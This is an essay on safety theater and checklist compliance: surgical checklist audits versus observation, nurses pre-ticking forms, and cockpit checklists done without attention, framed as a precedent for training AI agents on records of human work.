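# Safety theater and checklist compliance in human organizations as a precedent for AI agents

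## Prescribed work, actual work and the record of work

Safety theater is activity that appears to make people safer but doesn't, whether or not anyone means to deceive. A supervisor engages in it by ticking every box on a forklift inspection sheet without leaving the office. So does a company that sincerely holds an annual safety briefing that changes nobody's behavior. Checklist compliance is a narrower concept, concerned with whether people carried out the steps on a checklist, or at least recorded that they did. Since the 1950s, researchers in ergonomics, and later in safety science and sociology, have studied how far work departs from the official account of it. The subject now also matters to AI developers, because they train models on recordings of people at work and then use those models to do work that produces new records.

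### From the prescribed task to work-as-imagined

The distinction between prescribed and actual work comes from France, where psychologists in the years around the Second World War used aptitude tests to select adults for training courses. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, recounts how two of them, the neuropsychologist André Ombredane and the statistician Jean-Marie Faverge, found that the tests did not correspond to real work tasks. In their book *L'analyse du travail* (1955), they asked analysts to study what workers do and how they do it. The "what" is the requirements that the task imposes, and the "how" is the attitude and sequence of operations with which particular people actually meet them. Drawing heavily on Claude Shannon's information theory, Ombredane and Faverge added that a task's requirements vary from moment to moment, so workers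 have to pick out cues that reduce their uncertainty about what the task now requires. To understand a job, an analyst must therefore find out which cues the worker is watching, and job descriptions seldom list them.

French ergonomists came to distinguish "prescribed work" from "real work". The English counterparts are "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done", according to the opening chapter of Le Coze and Journé's *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024). The English terms spread through resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how things go right as well as how they fail. *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system* (2026), among others, credits the whole idea to Erik Hollnagel, one of that school's founders. Hollnagel himself points back to Ombredane and Faverge in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017).

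Work-as-imagined is what planners, managers and procedure writers suppose the work to be, and work-as-done is what people actually do. Hollnagel extends the first term to people's ideas about their own work. Somebody who plans their own morning soon notices when the plan fails and changes it, but a procedure writer working months earlier in another building gets no such correction. The writer also has to imagine the conditions of the work, for example that the right tool is in the drawer or that two people are on shift. Hollnagel concludes that nobody can prescribe work precisely, in practice or in principle, though chip makers and drug manufacturers come closer than most because they can afford to control the conditions. He supports this conclusion with argument rather than measurement, but decades of field observation support the weaker claim that procedures routinely leave things out.

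What people say or write about their work is distinct from both the prescribed work and the work they actually do. In *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, Shorrock (2020) gives several reasons why such accounts differ from work-as-done. The person giving the account may not know the work well, technical detail is hard to explain, and people may fear the consequences of being frank. In a later set of slides, *Mind the Gap* (2021), Shorrock calls work "taboo" when people do it but do not disclose it, and when it usually appears neither in the procedure nor in outsiders' picture of the job. One example in the slides is preparing intravenous injections.

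A record is the form, log or transcript that work leaves behind. Some records are disclosures, such as a signed inspection sheet. Others, such as a server's log of commands, are produced by a machine and do not depend on anyone's honesty. Either kind can differ from what managers imagined or what workers did, and even an honest record can mislead. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, draws on research into airline maintenance, where a mechanic signs off each completed job. Supervisors took the signature to mean that the mechanic had followed the applicable procedures. Mechanics used it to mean that they had finished the job despite missing parts or tools, on an aircraft that might have to leave again within half an hour. Someone reading the sheet later could not tell which meaning applied.

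### When departing from procedure is sensible

Dekker describes how those mechanics had built up an informal system of work, with unofficial notes that they passed to one another, because the official procedures did not fit the conditions on the line. They took pride in the expertise this involved, though an outsider would see routine non-conformity. Work-to-rule strikes are cruder evidence of the same mismatch, since employees put pressure on an employer by following every rule, and the job stops getting done. Hollnagel gives a smaller case in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019). Australian nurses were supposed to take equipment trolleys everywhere, yet could not take them into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they had to work out something else.

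A gap between procedure and practice is therefore neither misconduct in itself nor proof of good judgment. Rules have a long record of saving lives, and Le Coze, writing in the volume he edited with Journé, doubts that nuclear power or civil aviation could have become as reliable as they are without rules and compliance with them. He also recalls the 1842 train crash and fire at Meudon, where fifty-five passengers died, many of them because the controller had followed a rule and locked the carriage doors after departure. The railways then replaced that rule with a different one.

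Dekker warns that people can fail by sticking to a procedure when the situation calls for something else, or by improvising and getting it wrong. The pilots of the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 faced this choice with smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and suggested dumping fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. All 229 people on board died. The case is weak evidence against checklists, because nobody in the cockpit knew how badly damaged the aircraft was or whether a quicker landing was possible. Dekker objects to studies that blame accidents on the violations that preceded them, because safe operations may contain just as many violations. The same objection applies to collecting accidents in which people followed procedures and blaming their compliance.

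Successful adaptation can hide problems. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (2026) describes how clinicians work around badly designed software so well that the system appears to function, and managers take the absence of incidents to mean that no problem exists. Norsk Industri, the Norwegian industry federation, addresses the same difficulty in its guidance on work-as-imagined and work-as-done, which says workers should follow the rules and speak up when they cannot. This makes their adaptations visible in the record, provided that they are not penalized for speaking up.

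### Safety work, the safety of work, and theater

Managers and inspectors rarely see the work they are responsible for. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, gives the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even staff from the crew's own company have to phone the supervisor to find out where the crew is, and the crew works differently once a visitor arrives. Since inspectors cannot watch the job, they look at what they can get, which is mostly paperwork.

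Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" to mean activity done in the name of safety, such as forms, audits and briefings. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury, which in their talk they attribute to the surroundings, the people nearby, the way workers do the task and the tools they have. Safety work can affect these things only through a chain of causes. An induction course, for instance, has to change what a newcomer knows, that knowledge has to change what the newcomer does on site, and the new behavior has to make an injury less likely. The chain can fail at any link, and for a method statement that nobody reads, it fails at the first.

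Their central claim is that companies rely on evidence of safety work instead of measuring the safety of work, which is extremely hard to do. Rae's example in the talk is the "Take 5", a short hazard check that a worker makes before starting a job. A worker may do the check because it helps, but writes it down so that the company can later show somebody that it happened. Looking for hazards and filling in the card are separate acts, and people in the office see only the card.

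The 2019 paper offers a theoretical model and does not measure how much safety work is wasted. Fieldwork gives the model some support. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrative and social tasks and often could not state an objective for them. Rae and Provan do not conclude that organizations should drop such work. A company that could not convince regulators and clients that it was doing enough would soon be unable to operate, and Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a large difference, although it is hard to know when. Ruthanne Huising, a sociologist who has observed compliance officers for some twenty years, reports in Le Coze and Journé's volume that manuals, checklists and databases do not create compliance by themselves. She says officers narrow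 the gap by leaving their desks, learning how each part of the organization runs and fitting the rules to it. Safety work that accumulates without making operations safer is called safety clutter.

The phrase "safety theater" follows the older "security theater", which the American security technologist Bruce Schneier says he coined in 2003, in an essay collected under *Entries Tagged "security theater"*. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, applies it to measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. Examples include the National Guard soldiers who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 2001, and the guards in office lobbies who inspect photo identity cards, though nobody has explained what protection this gives. Schneier attributes such measures to politics, because frightened people want their leaders to do something and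 the measures that work best, such as investigation and intelligence, are largely invisible. In workplaces the audience is more often an auditor or a client than a frightened public, but visible activity has the same advantage over invisible activity. The definition does not require bad faith, since a lobby guard may well believe that checking identity cards makes the building safer.

### Agents and demonstrations

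A language model is a program that takes some text and produces a likely continuation of it. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or changing files. The model receives a task and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model writes the next command based on the updated text. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or somebody stops it. The process leaves a transcript of commands and outputs, often with the model's written reasoning in between.

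Developers can teach a model to act in this way by giving it demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of a skilled operator's observations and actions. Imitation learning trains a model to produce the actions in the demonstrations. For language models, developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and its training objective rewards agreement with the recorded action. Meta tried to gather such material from its own staff. In April 2026 it announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, because "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool and that Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to half an hour at a time. By September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee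 activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the company had suspended the programme after further trouble, including an internal leak of the collected data. Like the French ergonomists, Meta wanted to learn from real activity and not from manuals. But keystrokes and clicks are only the part of the activity that a machine can log. They do not include the cues the employee was watching, which Ombredane and Faverge thought the analyst most needed to find.

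### Deleting a database

Suppose that a company wants to retire an old test database, and that an operator has the job of deleting it. The written procedure has five lines:

1. Confirm the host name, that is, the name of the machine.
2. List the tables in the database.
3. Take a backup.
4. Read the results.
5. Delete the database.

A check is a step taken to find out whether it is safe to continue. Confirming the host name guards against running the right command on the wrong machine. Listing the tables guards against deleting one that people still use, such as this week's customer orders. The backup is mainly a precaution, but it is also a check, because an empty backup file is a reason to stop.

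The written procedure belongs to work-as-imagined. Someone wrote it in advance and assumed, among other things, that anyone could tell a test machine from a live one by its name. The visible commands belong to work-as-done, and there are only four for the five lines because line 4 has no command. Reading the results is also part of work-as-done, but it happens in the operator's head. The operator compares the name on the screen with the name in the request, notices any table that should not be in a test database, and is ready to abandon the job. The log records the commands and when the operator gave them, and also the outputs if the company has set it up to do so. A logged output proves that there was a result to read, but not that the operator read it.

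On an ordinary day, the machine is the right one and the backup is sound, so an attentive operator and an inattentive one run the same four commands and leave nearly the same log. If the host name is wrong, the attentive operator stops after the first command, while the inattentive one deletes a live database and leaves a log showing every prescribed command in order. An auditor can also find a missing step where there was no danger. For example, an operator who created the database ten minutes earlier and knows it is empty might sensibly skip the backup.

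A learner who sees only the record, whether a new employee studying old logs or a model in training, has all the commands and, with patience and enough logs, could reconstruct most of the procedure. The record clearly shows how the operator interpreted the results only where that interpretation changed what the operator did next, and a year of ordinary days may contain no such entry.

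## Why completed forms do not show that the checks were made

A server writes its log as the commands run, whereas a person can tick a box before the work, after it, or without doing it. To find out how well the ticks match the work, somebody has to watch the work and compare it with the form. Researchers have done this most often in surgery. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008, and most operating rooms worldwide now have to use it. Studies disagree about how many deaths it prevents, partly because it is often unclear whether the surgical teams being studied used it.

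The team should go through the checklist's three phases aloud. Sign-in takes place before the anesthetic. Staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site, and they ask about allergies and the risk of heavy bleeding. A tutorial from WFSA, the world federation of anesthesiologists' societies, says the surgeon should ideally be there but need not be. Time-out comes just before the first cut. The team members introduce themselves and confirm the patient, procedure and site again, and the surgeon and anesthesiologist mention anything they think might go wrong. Sign-out, which some hospitals call the debriefing, comes before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm the count of needles, instruments and sponges, check the labels on specimens and raise any concerns about the patient's recovery.

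Some hospitals publish their checklist completion rates, which can be close to perfect. CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023) lists one hospital's rates as between 97% and 100% in every half-year from 2013 to 2019. In 2016 the hospital recorded a completed checklist for all 7,548 of its operations. Such figures don't show whether staff made the checks or only filled in the forms.

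### Records compared with observation

*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients' notes at the authors' own hospital showed 100% compliance, while auditors who watched operations found 3.5%. The lower figure is probably the share of operations in which the team did the whole checklist properly. An average over single items could hardly fall so low, because teams elsewhere nearly always confirm at least the patient's name.

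The hospital then replaced its paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and publicity campaign across the professions, coached selected staff, and adjusted the process in response to feedback. Over five observed audits, compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. Because the hospital made these changes together, nobody can say how much each one contributed, and staff who knew about the campaign may have tried harder when an auditor was in the room. An audit of the notes would not have shown the improvement, because the documented rate was already 100%.

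Other hospitals have the same problem. In *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017) used trained observers to watch operations at 11 hospitals and also audited the medical records. The observers saw staff complete an average of 27% of the checklist's components, while the records showed 86%. Staff confirmed the correct patient in 99% of the observed cases and the correct procedure in 97%, but they asked about allergies in 80% and checked the instrument count in only 56%. These were the items staff addressed most often, so for the average to be 27%, they must have rarely mentioned most of the others.

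An observer can miss things in a busy operating room, and nobody can replay what that person saw, so two research groups have used the OR Black Box, a system that records video and sound there. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with their electronic records. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items. The records correctly showed that sign-in and time-out took place in every operation, but they overstated how many items staff completed. The video showed staff completing 47% of the items on average, while the records showed 89%. The records also contained a sign-out for 42 operations, although the teams held one in only 36, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs did not take place.

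Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud during the right phase, so their 47% is a stricter figure than it looks. Staff did check the anesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the patient's blood, but in 44 of the 45 operations nobody said so, and the study marked those checks as missed. The teams also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but that item scored 42% because they often counted more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to belong to sign-out. The study therefore measured how much of the prescribed conversation took place, and teams may have taken more of the precautions than the score suggests. Strict scoring makes sense because the checklist exists partly to give everyone in the room the same information, and because an early count misses any sponge that somebody uses afterward.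 The written record also sometimes understated what staff did. They confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in in all 45 operations, but the nurses ticked that box in only 39.

The second group, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), looked only at the time-out. Their study, *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, covered 212 procedures on blood vessels at one center. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the items on average, but the video showed that they completed 46.8%. In about one procedure in eight, the team never began a time-out. More experienced surgeons were less likely to begin or finish one. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study in the same journal, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that the team in Belgium used a paper checklist for 70 of the procedures and an electronic one for 142. Teams completed fewer items with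 the electronic version, although the raters saw no difference in how well people communicated or took part.

Surgical Safety Technologies, the Toronto company behind the recorder, has a commercial interest in results like these. Møller and colleagues assessed their videos at its premises, and the company promotes the Rennie study on its website. But Giles and colleagues found a larger gap using human observers, as did Brown and colleagues. The gap was smaller at an American hospital described in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. The hospital had reported 97.6% compliance, but in sound recordings it made afterwards, teams executed the checklist precisely in 73.6% of cases.

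| Study | What counted as compliance | In the record or report | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Compliance with the checklist, probably as a whole, as auditors saw it | 100% | 3.5% |
| Giles and colleagues | Average share of checklist components that staff addressed | 86% | 27% |
| Møller and colleagues | Average share of 28 items that somebody said aloud in the right phase | 89% | 47% |
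| Rennie and colleagues | Average share of time-out items that the team completed | 95.5% | 46.8% |

The last column can't be used to rank hospitals, because its figures measure compliance in different ways. A team that covers 27 of 28 items in every operation would score 96% on an average of items and zero on a measure that requires the whole checklist. Some researchers also assess how the team behaved. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), which covers 294 operations in the United Kingdom, checked whether the team communicated every point of information at each time-out, whether everyone was present and whether they took an active part. Alberta Health Services, which runs hospitals in the Canadian province, gives its auditors a much looser rule, under which the checklist is complete when the surgical team determines that it has completed all the necessary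 steps. A team's record can hardly be wrong under that rule, because the auditor is measuring the team's own opinion.

### How nurses come to tick boxes in advance

These comparisons do not explain why a nurse would tick a box for a check that did not happen. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, studied this at a large teaching hospital in Ontario. They watched 51 operations over 185 hours, interviewed nurses on the spot and spoke to people who had designed or introduced the checklist there. The province required hospitals to report the percentage of operations in which teams had used the checklist, and it linked this figure to funding decisions, but nobody audited the reports at the time.

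The hospital drew its percentage from a compliance form in the electronic patient record. The circulating nurse, who handles the documentation while others operate, had to fill it in. Surgeons generally led the checklist, so the nurse was recording what other people did, most of them senior to the nurse. The researchers never saw a surgeon pause to let the nurse keep track. A nurse who noticed a missing item could not easily tell whether the surgeon had forgotten it or had left it out for a good medical reason, and asking could be unpleasant. An anesthetist who answered the researchers' survey described disrespectful behavior in the operating room that had no apparent consequences.

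The form had a "no" box, but it highlighted the "yes" fields in red. Most of the nurses did not consider "no" a workable answer, and some did not think it was an answer at all. One wrote in the survey that staff had to mark "yes" even when the team had skipped part of the checklist, because otherwise they could not complete the chart.

Staff who reviewed charts treated an empty box as a charting error and sent it back for correction, sometimes three weeks later. The alert went to the nurse who had finished the chart, who might not have been in the room for that step. One nurse explained that by then you would not remember what had happened, so "you'll always say 'yes'". Asking the surgeon did not help, because the surgeon would reply that of course the team had done it. The reviewers were looking for incomplete charts, so a nurse who ticked the box falsely avoided the extra work and possible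 visit from the manager that an honest blank would bring.

The end of an operation was also a bad time for paperwork. To confirm the debriefing, the nurse had to return to a screen in the chart that a colleague might have filled in hours earlier. People were leaving and the room had to be ready for the next patient, so the box was easy to forget. Many nurses avoided this by ticking every box near the start, while they had the screen open for other reasons.

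A nurse whom the researchers call Amelia showed one of them a fully ticked form while the team was still anesthetizing the patient. She said that the team always ran the checklist, that she disliked being disciplined for not filling in the form properly, and that the hospital had a goal of 100% for complete charts. The researchers rarely saw a debriefing, and the nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", yet the debriefing boxes were always ticked. Like the signatures of Dekker's airline mechanics, the ticks had come to mean something in practice that an outsider would not guess, in this case that the chart was finished.

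Facey and colleagues call this arrangement a moral hazard, an economist's term for when one party can take risks and someone else bears the consequences. Surgeons could skip the checklist without getting into trouble. Nurses had to break their profession's documentation rules to cover the omission, and falsifying a patient record is professional misconduct. One nurse said the hospital's attempt to discipline people for ticking items in advance failed because its own software did not meet the nursing standards.

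The study covers one hospital, mainly from the nurses' perspective, and was not designed to estimate how common the practice is elsewhere. The practice did not surprise the clinicians on the research team, however. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues had earlier interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists from small, large and teaching hospitals, and concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not. The Copenhagen hospital divided the work in a similar way. Only the operating room nurses could tick the items, while gynecologists voiced nearly all of the time-outs. But the hospital's software did not store when each step took place, so Møller and colleagues could not tell from the record whether the team had done it at the right moment.

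### How much a tick can tell a reader

Probability theory has a measure of how much a tick should change a reader's mind. The likelihood ratio compares how often the box is ticked when staff did the check with how often it is ticked when they did not:

likelihood ratio = P(tick given done) / P(tick given not done)

After seeing a tick, the reader multiplies their initial odds that the check took place by this ratio. Suppose that teams do a certain check in half of all operations, so the initial odds are 1 to 1, and that nurses tick the box in 95% of the operations where the team did the check and in 10% of those where it did not. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. A tick therefore raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%, so the form is useful even though it contains mistakes.

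Now suppose that nurses tick the box every time. Both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the reader's odds stay at 1 to 1 after seeing the form. The hospital that Brown and colleagues studied had this problem at the start. Every record showed compliance, but the real rate was about 3.5%, so a reader should have put the chance that the team had complied at about 3.5%, with or without a completed form.

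Ticking in advance almost automatically leads to a ratio of 1. A nurse who ticks the debriefing box before the first cut cannot base the tick on whether the debriefing later happens. The tick could still carry some information if the nurse knew which surgeons tended to hold debriefings and ticked the box only for them, but it carries none if nurses tick the box for everyone and do not return to correct it.

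The Copenhagen figures give the ratio for real forms. At time-out, nurses ticked the surgical site item in all 45 operations, and somebody confirmed the site aloud in 34. The tick rate was therefore 100% both in those 34 operations and in the other 11, so the ratio is exactly 1.

An item can be useless as evidence even when nurses often leave it blank. One item at sign-in concerns aspiration, the danger that the patient will breathe in the contents of the stomach. Nurses ticked it in 31 operations and staff talked about it in 30, so a manager comparing the totals would think the record was accurate. But the record and the video agreed in only 58% of the operations. From these figures, we can calculate that nurses ticked the item in 21 of the 30 operations where staff raised the subject (70%) and in 10 of the 15 where they did not (67%). A tick was therefore only 1.05 times as likely when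 staff raised the subject. For the allergy item, the ratio is about 1.2. The numbers are small. They also relate ticks only to what people said aloud, so a tick might still be evidence of a check that somebody made silently.

Nurses apparently either filled in or skipped seven of the sign-in items as a group, whatever the team had discussed. In 31 of the 45 operations, they ticked all seven, which included aspiration, blood loss and the anesthesia machine. In the other 14, they made only two of a possible 98 ticks. On video, the number of operations in which staff mentioned an item ranged from 30 for aspiration to one for the anesthesia machine.

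A form with a completion rate near 100% may still be informative. If a hospital's teams carry out the checks in 98% of operations, honest nurses will tick 98% of the forms. How strongly a tick indicates that the checks were made depends on how often nurses also tick the form in the remaining 2%. A count of ticks cannot show this, so somebody has to find operations in which the team skipped the checks and look at their forms.

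Blanks can also be evidence. In the invented example, where nurses ticked 95% of the checks that teams made and 10% of those they skipped, a blank would lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a check was made from 50% to about 5%, a bigger shift than a tick would produce. A hospital that sends back every blank until somebody ticks it therefore removes the entries its managers could have learned the most from.

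### Being watched

Direct observation can also mislead, because people often behave differently when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). Turley and Brindle argue that a permanent recorder reduces this effect because staff gradually stop noticing the equipment. The Copenhagen recorder had been running for nearly a year before the study, but all staff had given written consent to the recording, and nobody knows how the same teams behave when the system is off. If they are less careful then, the completed forms overstate what they ordinarily do by even more than the video suggests.

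Hand washing offers a clearer test, because a machine can count how often people use a dispenser whether or not an auditor is there. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system*, tracked the position of a hospital's hand-hygiene auditors and logged every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers. People used hallway dispensers that an auditor could see 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of the auditors' sight at the same time. The rate rose only after an auditor arrived, and it did not change significantly inside patients' rooms. A dispenser count cannot show whether people cleaned their hands at the right moment, but it does show that the auditors' presence raised the activity they were measuring. The auditors could have recorded everything they saw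 correctly and still given the hospital a misleading rate.

Staff in that study did more of what the auditors were counting. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined whether inspection also affects what happens to patients. At nearly 2,000 hospitals that had surprise visits from accreditation inspectors, they compared older patients admitted during the week of the visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, against 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the rate fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

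These differences are small, but when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, they almost never got a fall as large. The visits were unannounced and the patients in both groups were similar, so a change in who was admitted probably does not explain the fall. Tidier paperwork alone would not keep patients alive, so staff presumably did something differently at the bedside while the inspectors were in the building. The researchers could not identify what, and their other measures, including the length of patients' stays, did not change significantly.

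## How a check can be carried out without attention

In the hospital studies, staff often ticked a box for a check that nobody had made. A person can also make a check in good faith and still not take in the result. On August 14, 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, with its cabin pressurization set to manual, apparently because maintenance workers had left it there. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight preparations, during the checklist before engine start and again during the checklist after takeoff. They later passed out from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on by autopilot until its engines stopped, and all 121 people on board died.

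*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study of airline crews, begins with this accident. Nobody survived to say whether the pilots had looked at the switch. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article on the same research, describes how a pilot might miss it. The pilot glances over an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors, and everything seems to be in its usual place. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks again at only the landing altitude selector but replies "Set" for the whole panel.

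### How looking turns into expecting

Airline crews normally set the controls from memory and then use the checklist to verify the most important ones. One pilot reads out an item, such as "landing gear". The other looks at it and gives the standard answer, "down, three green", and the first pilot confirms that this is right. The procedure therefore has two safeguards. The crew deals with each of these controls twice, which *Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993) calls set-up redundancy, and two people look at it, which the paper calls mutual redundancy.

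Both safeguards depend on somebody looking, and practice makes looking seem unnecessary. Dismukes and Berman explain that with enough repetition a simple task becomes fast and almost effortless, until hearing the checklist item may be enough to trigger the answer. The pilot may not realize that they didn't look. Reading each line off the card and pausing over it then feels cumbersome, and it slows down a crew that is often in a hurry to leave.

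Even a pilot who does look may see what they expect. The switch was in the right position on nearly every earlier flight, and the pilot remembers setting it a few minutes ago, though that memory may come from the previous flight, perhaps that same morning. With such a strong expectation, a pilot can glance at a wrongly set switch and be sure it is right. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". They admit that their psychological explanations are somewhat speculative, but many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a wrongly set item, perceived it as correct and answered accordingly.

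Pilots can confirm the wrong setting on a checklist even when they know the right one. In the longer NASA report behind their paper, Degani and Wiener (1991) reproduce a pilot's account of a takeoff on a very hot day. Both pilots had worked out that they needed flap setting 5 instead of the usual 1. They then set the flaps to 1 and confirmed 1 when they reached that line of the checklist. The pilot noticed the mistake halfway down the runway.

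In 1988, Delta flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed just after lifting off from Dallas-Fort Worth. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed, and did not notice in time. Yet the cockpit recording contains the correct checklist exchange. The second officer said "flaps", and in less than a second the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light", which should have required looking at a handle, a dial and a lamp. A check is empty if its result could not have changed what the person did next. The timing suggests that the first officer would have given the same answer wherever the flaps were, which would make this check empty.

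Pilots rarely find out that their checking has become careless. As long as the switch is in the right place, a careful look and a careless one both end in a correct answer and a normal flight. Dismukes and Berman think a pilot's habits can erode for years without the pilot noticing.

### What observers saw in the cockpit

Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 crews on 72 flights at one large American airline. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying and took no notes during the flights. At night, some pilots took the checklist card from its slot but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card, left it where it was and recited the items from memory. Some pilots read out several items at once and got a string of answers back. In some cockpits, the pilot reading the list never looked up to see whether the answers were true. Degani and Wiener did not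 set out to produce statistics, so their paper shows that these habits existed but not how common they were.

For a study with Dismukes, Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and tried to record every deviation from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899. Of these, 314 concerned operating the aircraft, such as setting up its systems or planning for bad weather. The other 585 concerned checklists and monitoring, which are supposed to catch such mistakes.

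| Activity | What the crew did | Times seen |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Worked straight from the list, without first setting or checking the items from memory | 48 |
| Checklist | Answered without looking or before looking, or called a wrongly set item correct | 43 |
| Checklist | Left out an item, or gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer | 42 |
| Checklist | Started the checklist at a bad moment | 31 |
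| Checklist | Recited the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Checklist | Failed to call for the checklist | 13 |
| Monitoring | Left out a required callout or made it late | 211 |
| Monitoring | Left out a required verification | 113 |
| Monitoring | Lost track of the aircraft's state or position | 67 |

The 43 answers in the second row are the clearest evidence of inattentive checking. In one of them, a captain answered "on" for an air supply that was off. But Berman had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. A pilot who faced the panel without noticing what it showed would have seemed compliant to him, unless the switch was wrong. The 43 therefore probably leave out most cases of looking without seeing, though they may also include a few pilots who checked the panel by moving only their eyes. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could test whether a second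 would have recorded the same things.

Crews deviated an average of 15 times per flight, but they had a great many chances to do so. At one of the airlines, the routine checklists contained 197 items and responses, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of occasions. In 31 flights that the researchers analyzed for consequences, 460 of 518 deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, and 44 put the aircraft into a state that the crew then had to correct.

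Crews do occasionally need the checklist, however. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) looked at 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the pilots forgot a critical task and then failed to catch the omission with the checklist.

### Leaving a check out

Berman often could not tell whether a pilot had skipped something on purpose. Investigators of a crash at Bedford, Massachusetts, had enough data to form a view on that question. On the evening of May 31, 2014, the crew of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off with the gust lock on. The lock holds the control surfaces still to protect them from wind while the aircraft is parked. The jet ran off the end of the runway and burned, and all seven people on board died.

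The manufacturer's checklist required the pilots to test the controls after starting the engines by moving each one as far as it would go in both directions. With the lock on, the controls would not have moved properly, and the crew would have discovered the problem before leaving the parking area. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that they had not made this check. According to NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the aircraft's recorder held data on 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots, including the last one. They had made a complete control check before two of them and a partial one before 16. The investigators concluded that the pilots skipped the check intentionally and habitually.

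They could not ask the pilots why, but they thought the crew had gradually stopped following the procedure. A pilot who had flown with one of the two men several years earlier remembered him doing the full check before every flight. Since then, the two had flown almost exclusively with each other, and the check had presumably never found anything wrong. Pilots at a large airline keep flying with new colleagues, who might be surprised by a missing step, but these two rarely did. The company had passed two safety audits, but at the second, in 2012, the auditors did not observe a flight because none was scheduled.

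During the same takeoff, the pilots probably made one check inattentively. At about 60 knots, air flowing over the tail normally pushes the control yoke back from its forward position, and the pilot should confirm that it has moved. The tail surfaces had moved correctly on all 175 earlier takeoffs, but this time they did not move, and neither pilot said anything. The NTSB thinks the pilots were not watching closely because they had probably never known this check to fail and had a lot else to look at. The pilot at the controls was also preoccupied with throttles that would not go fully forward.

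A skipped check is easier to detect than one done without attention. An omitted control check shows up in the flight data because the controls do not move, and a company that reviewed the data could have confronted the crew. A pilot's glance at the yoke leaves no trace on a normal takeoff, just as the database operator's reading of the results left none in the log. A pilot who decides to skip a check also knows that they are breaking the rule, at least until the habit sets in, whereas one who looks without seeing believes that they have followed it, so a reminder is unlikely to change much.

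After the accident, the National Business Aviation Association looked for the same omission in other crews. Its *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. Crews made no valid control check before 2.03% of the flights and an incomplete one before 15.62%. The Bedford pilots were an extreme case, but many other crews took shortcuts. The share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% afterward, but incomplete checks remained about as common. Only about 1% of business operators had a program to monitor flight data at the time. These operators were probably among the more careful ones, so the rates elsewhere may be higher.

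### Why people miss rare faults

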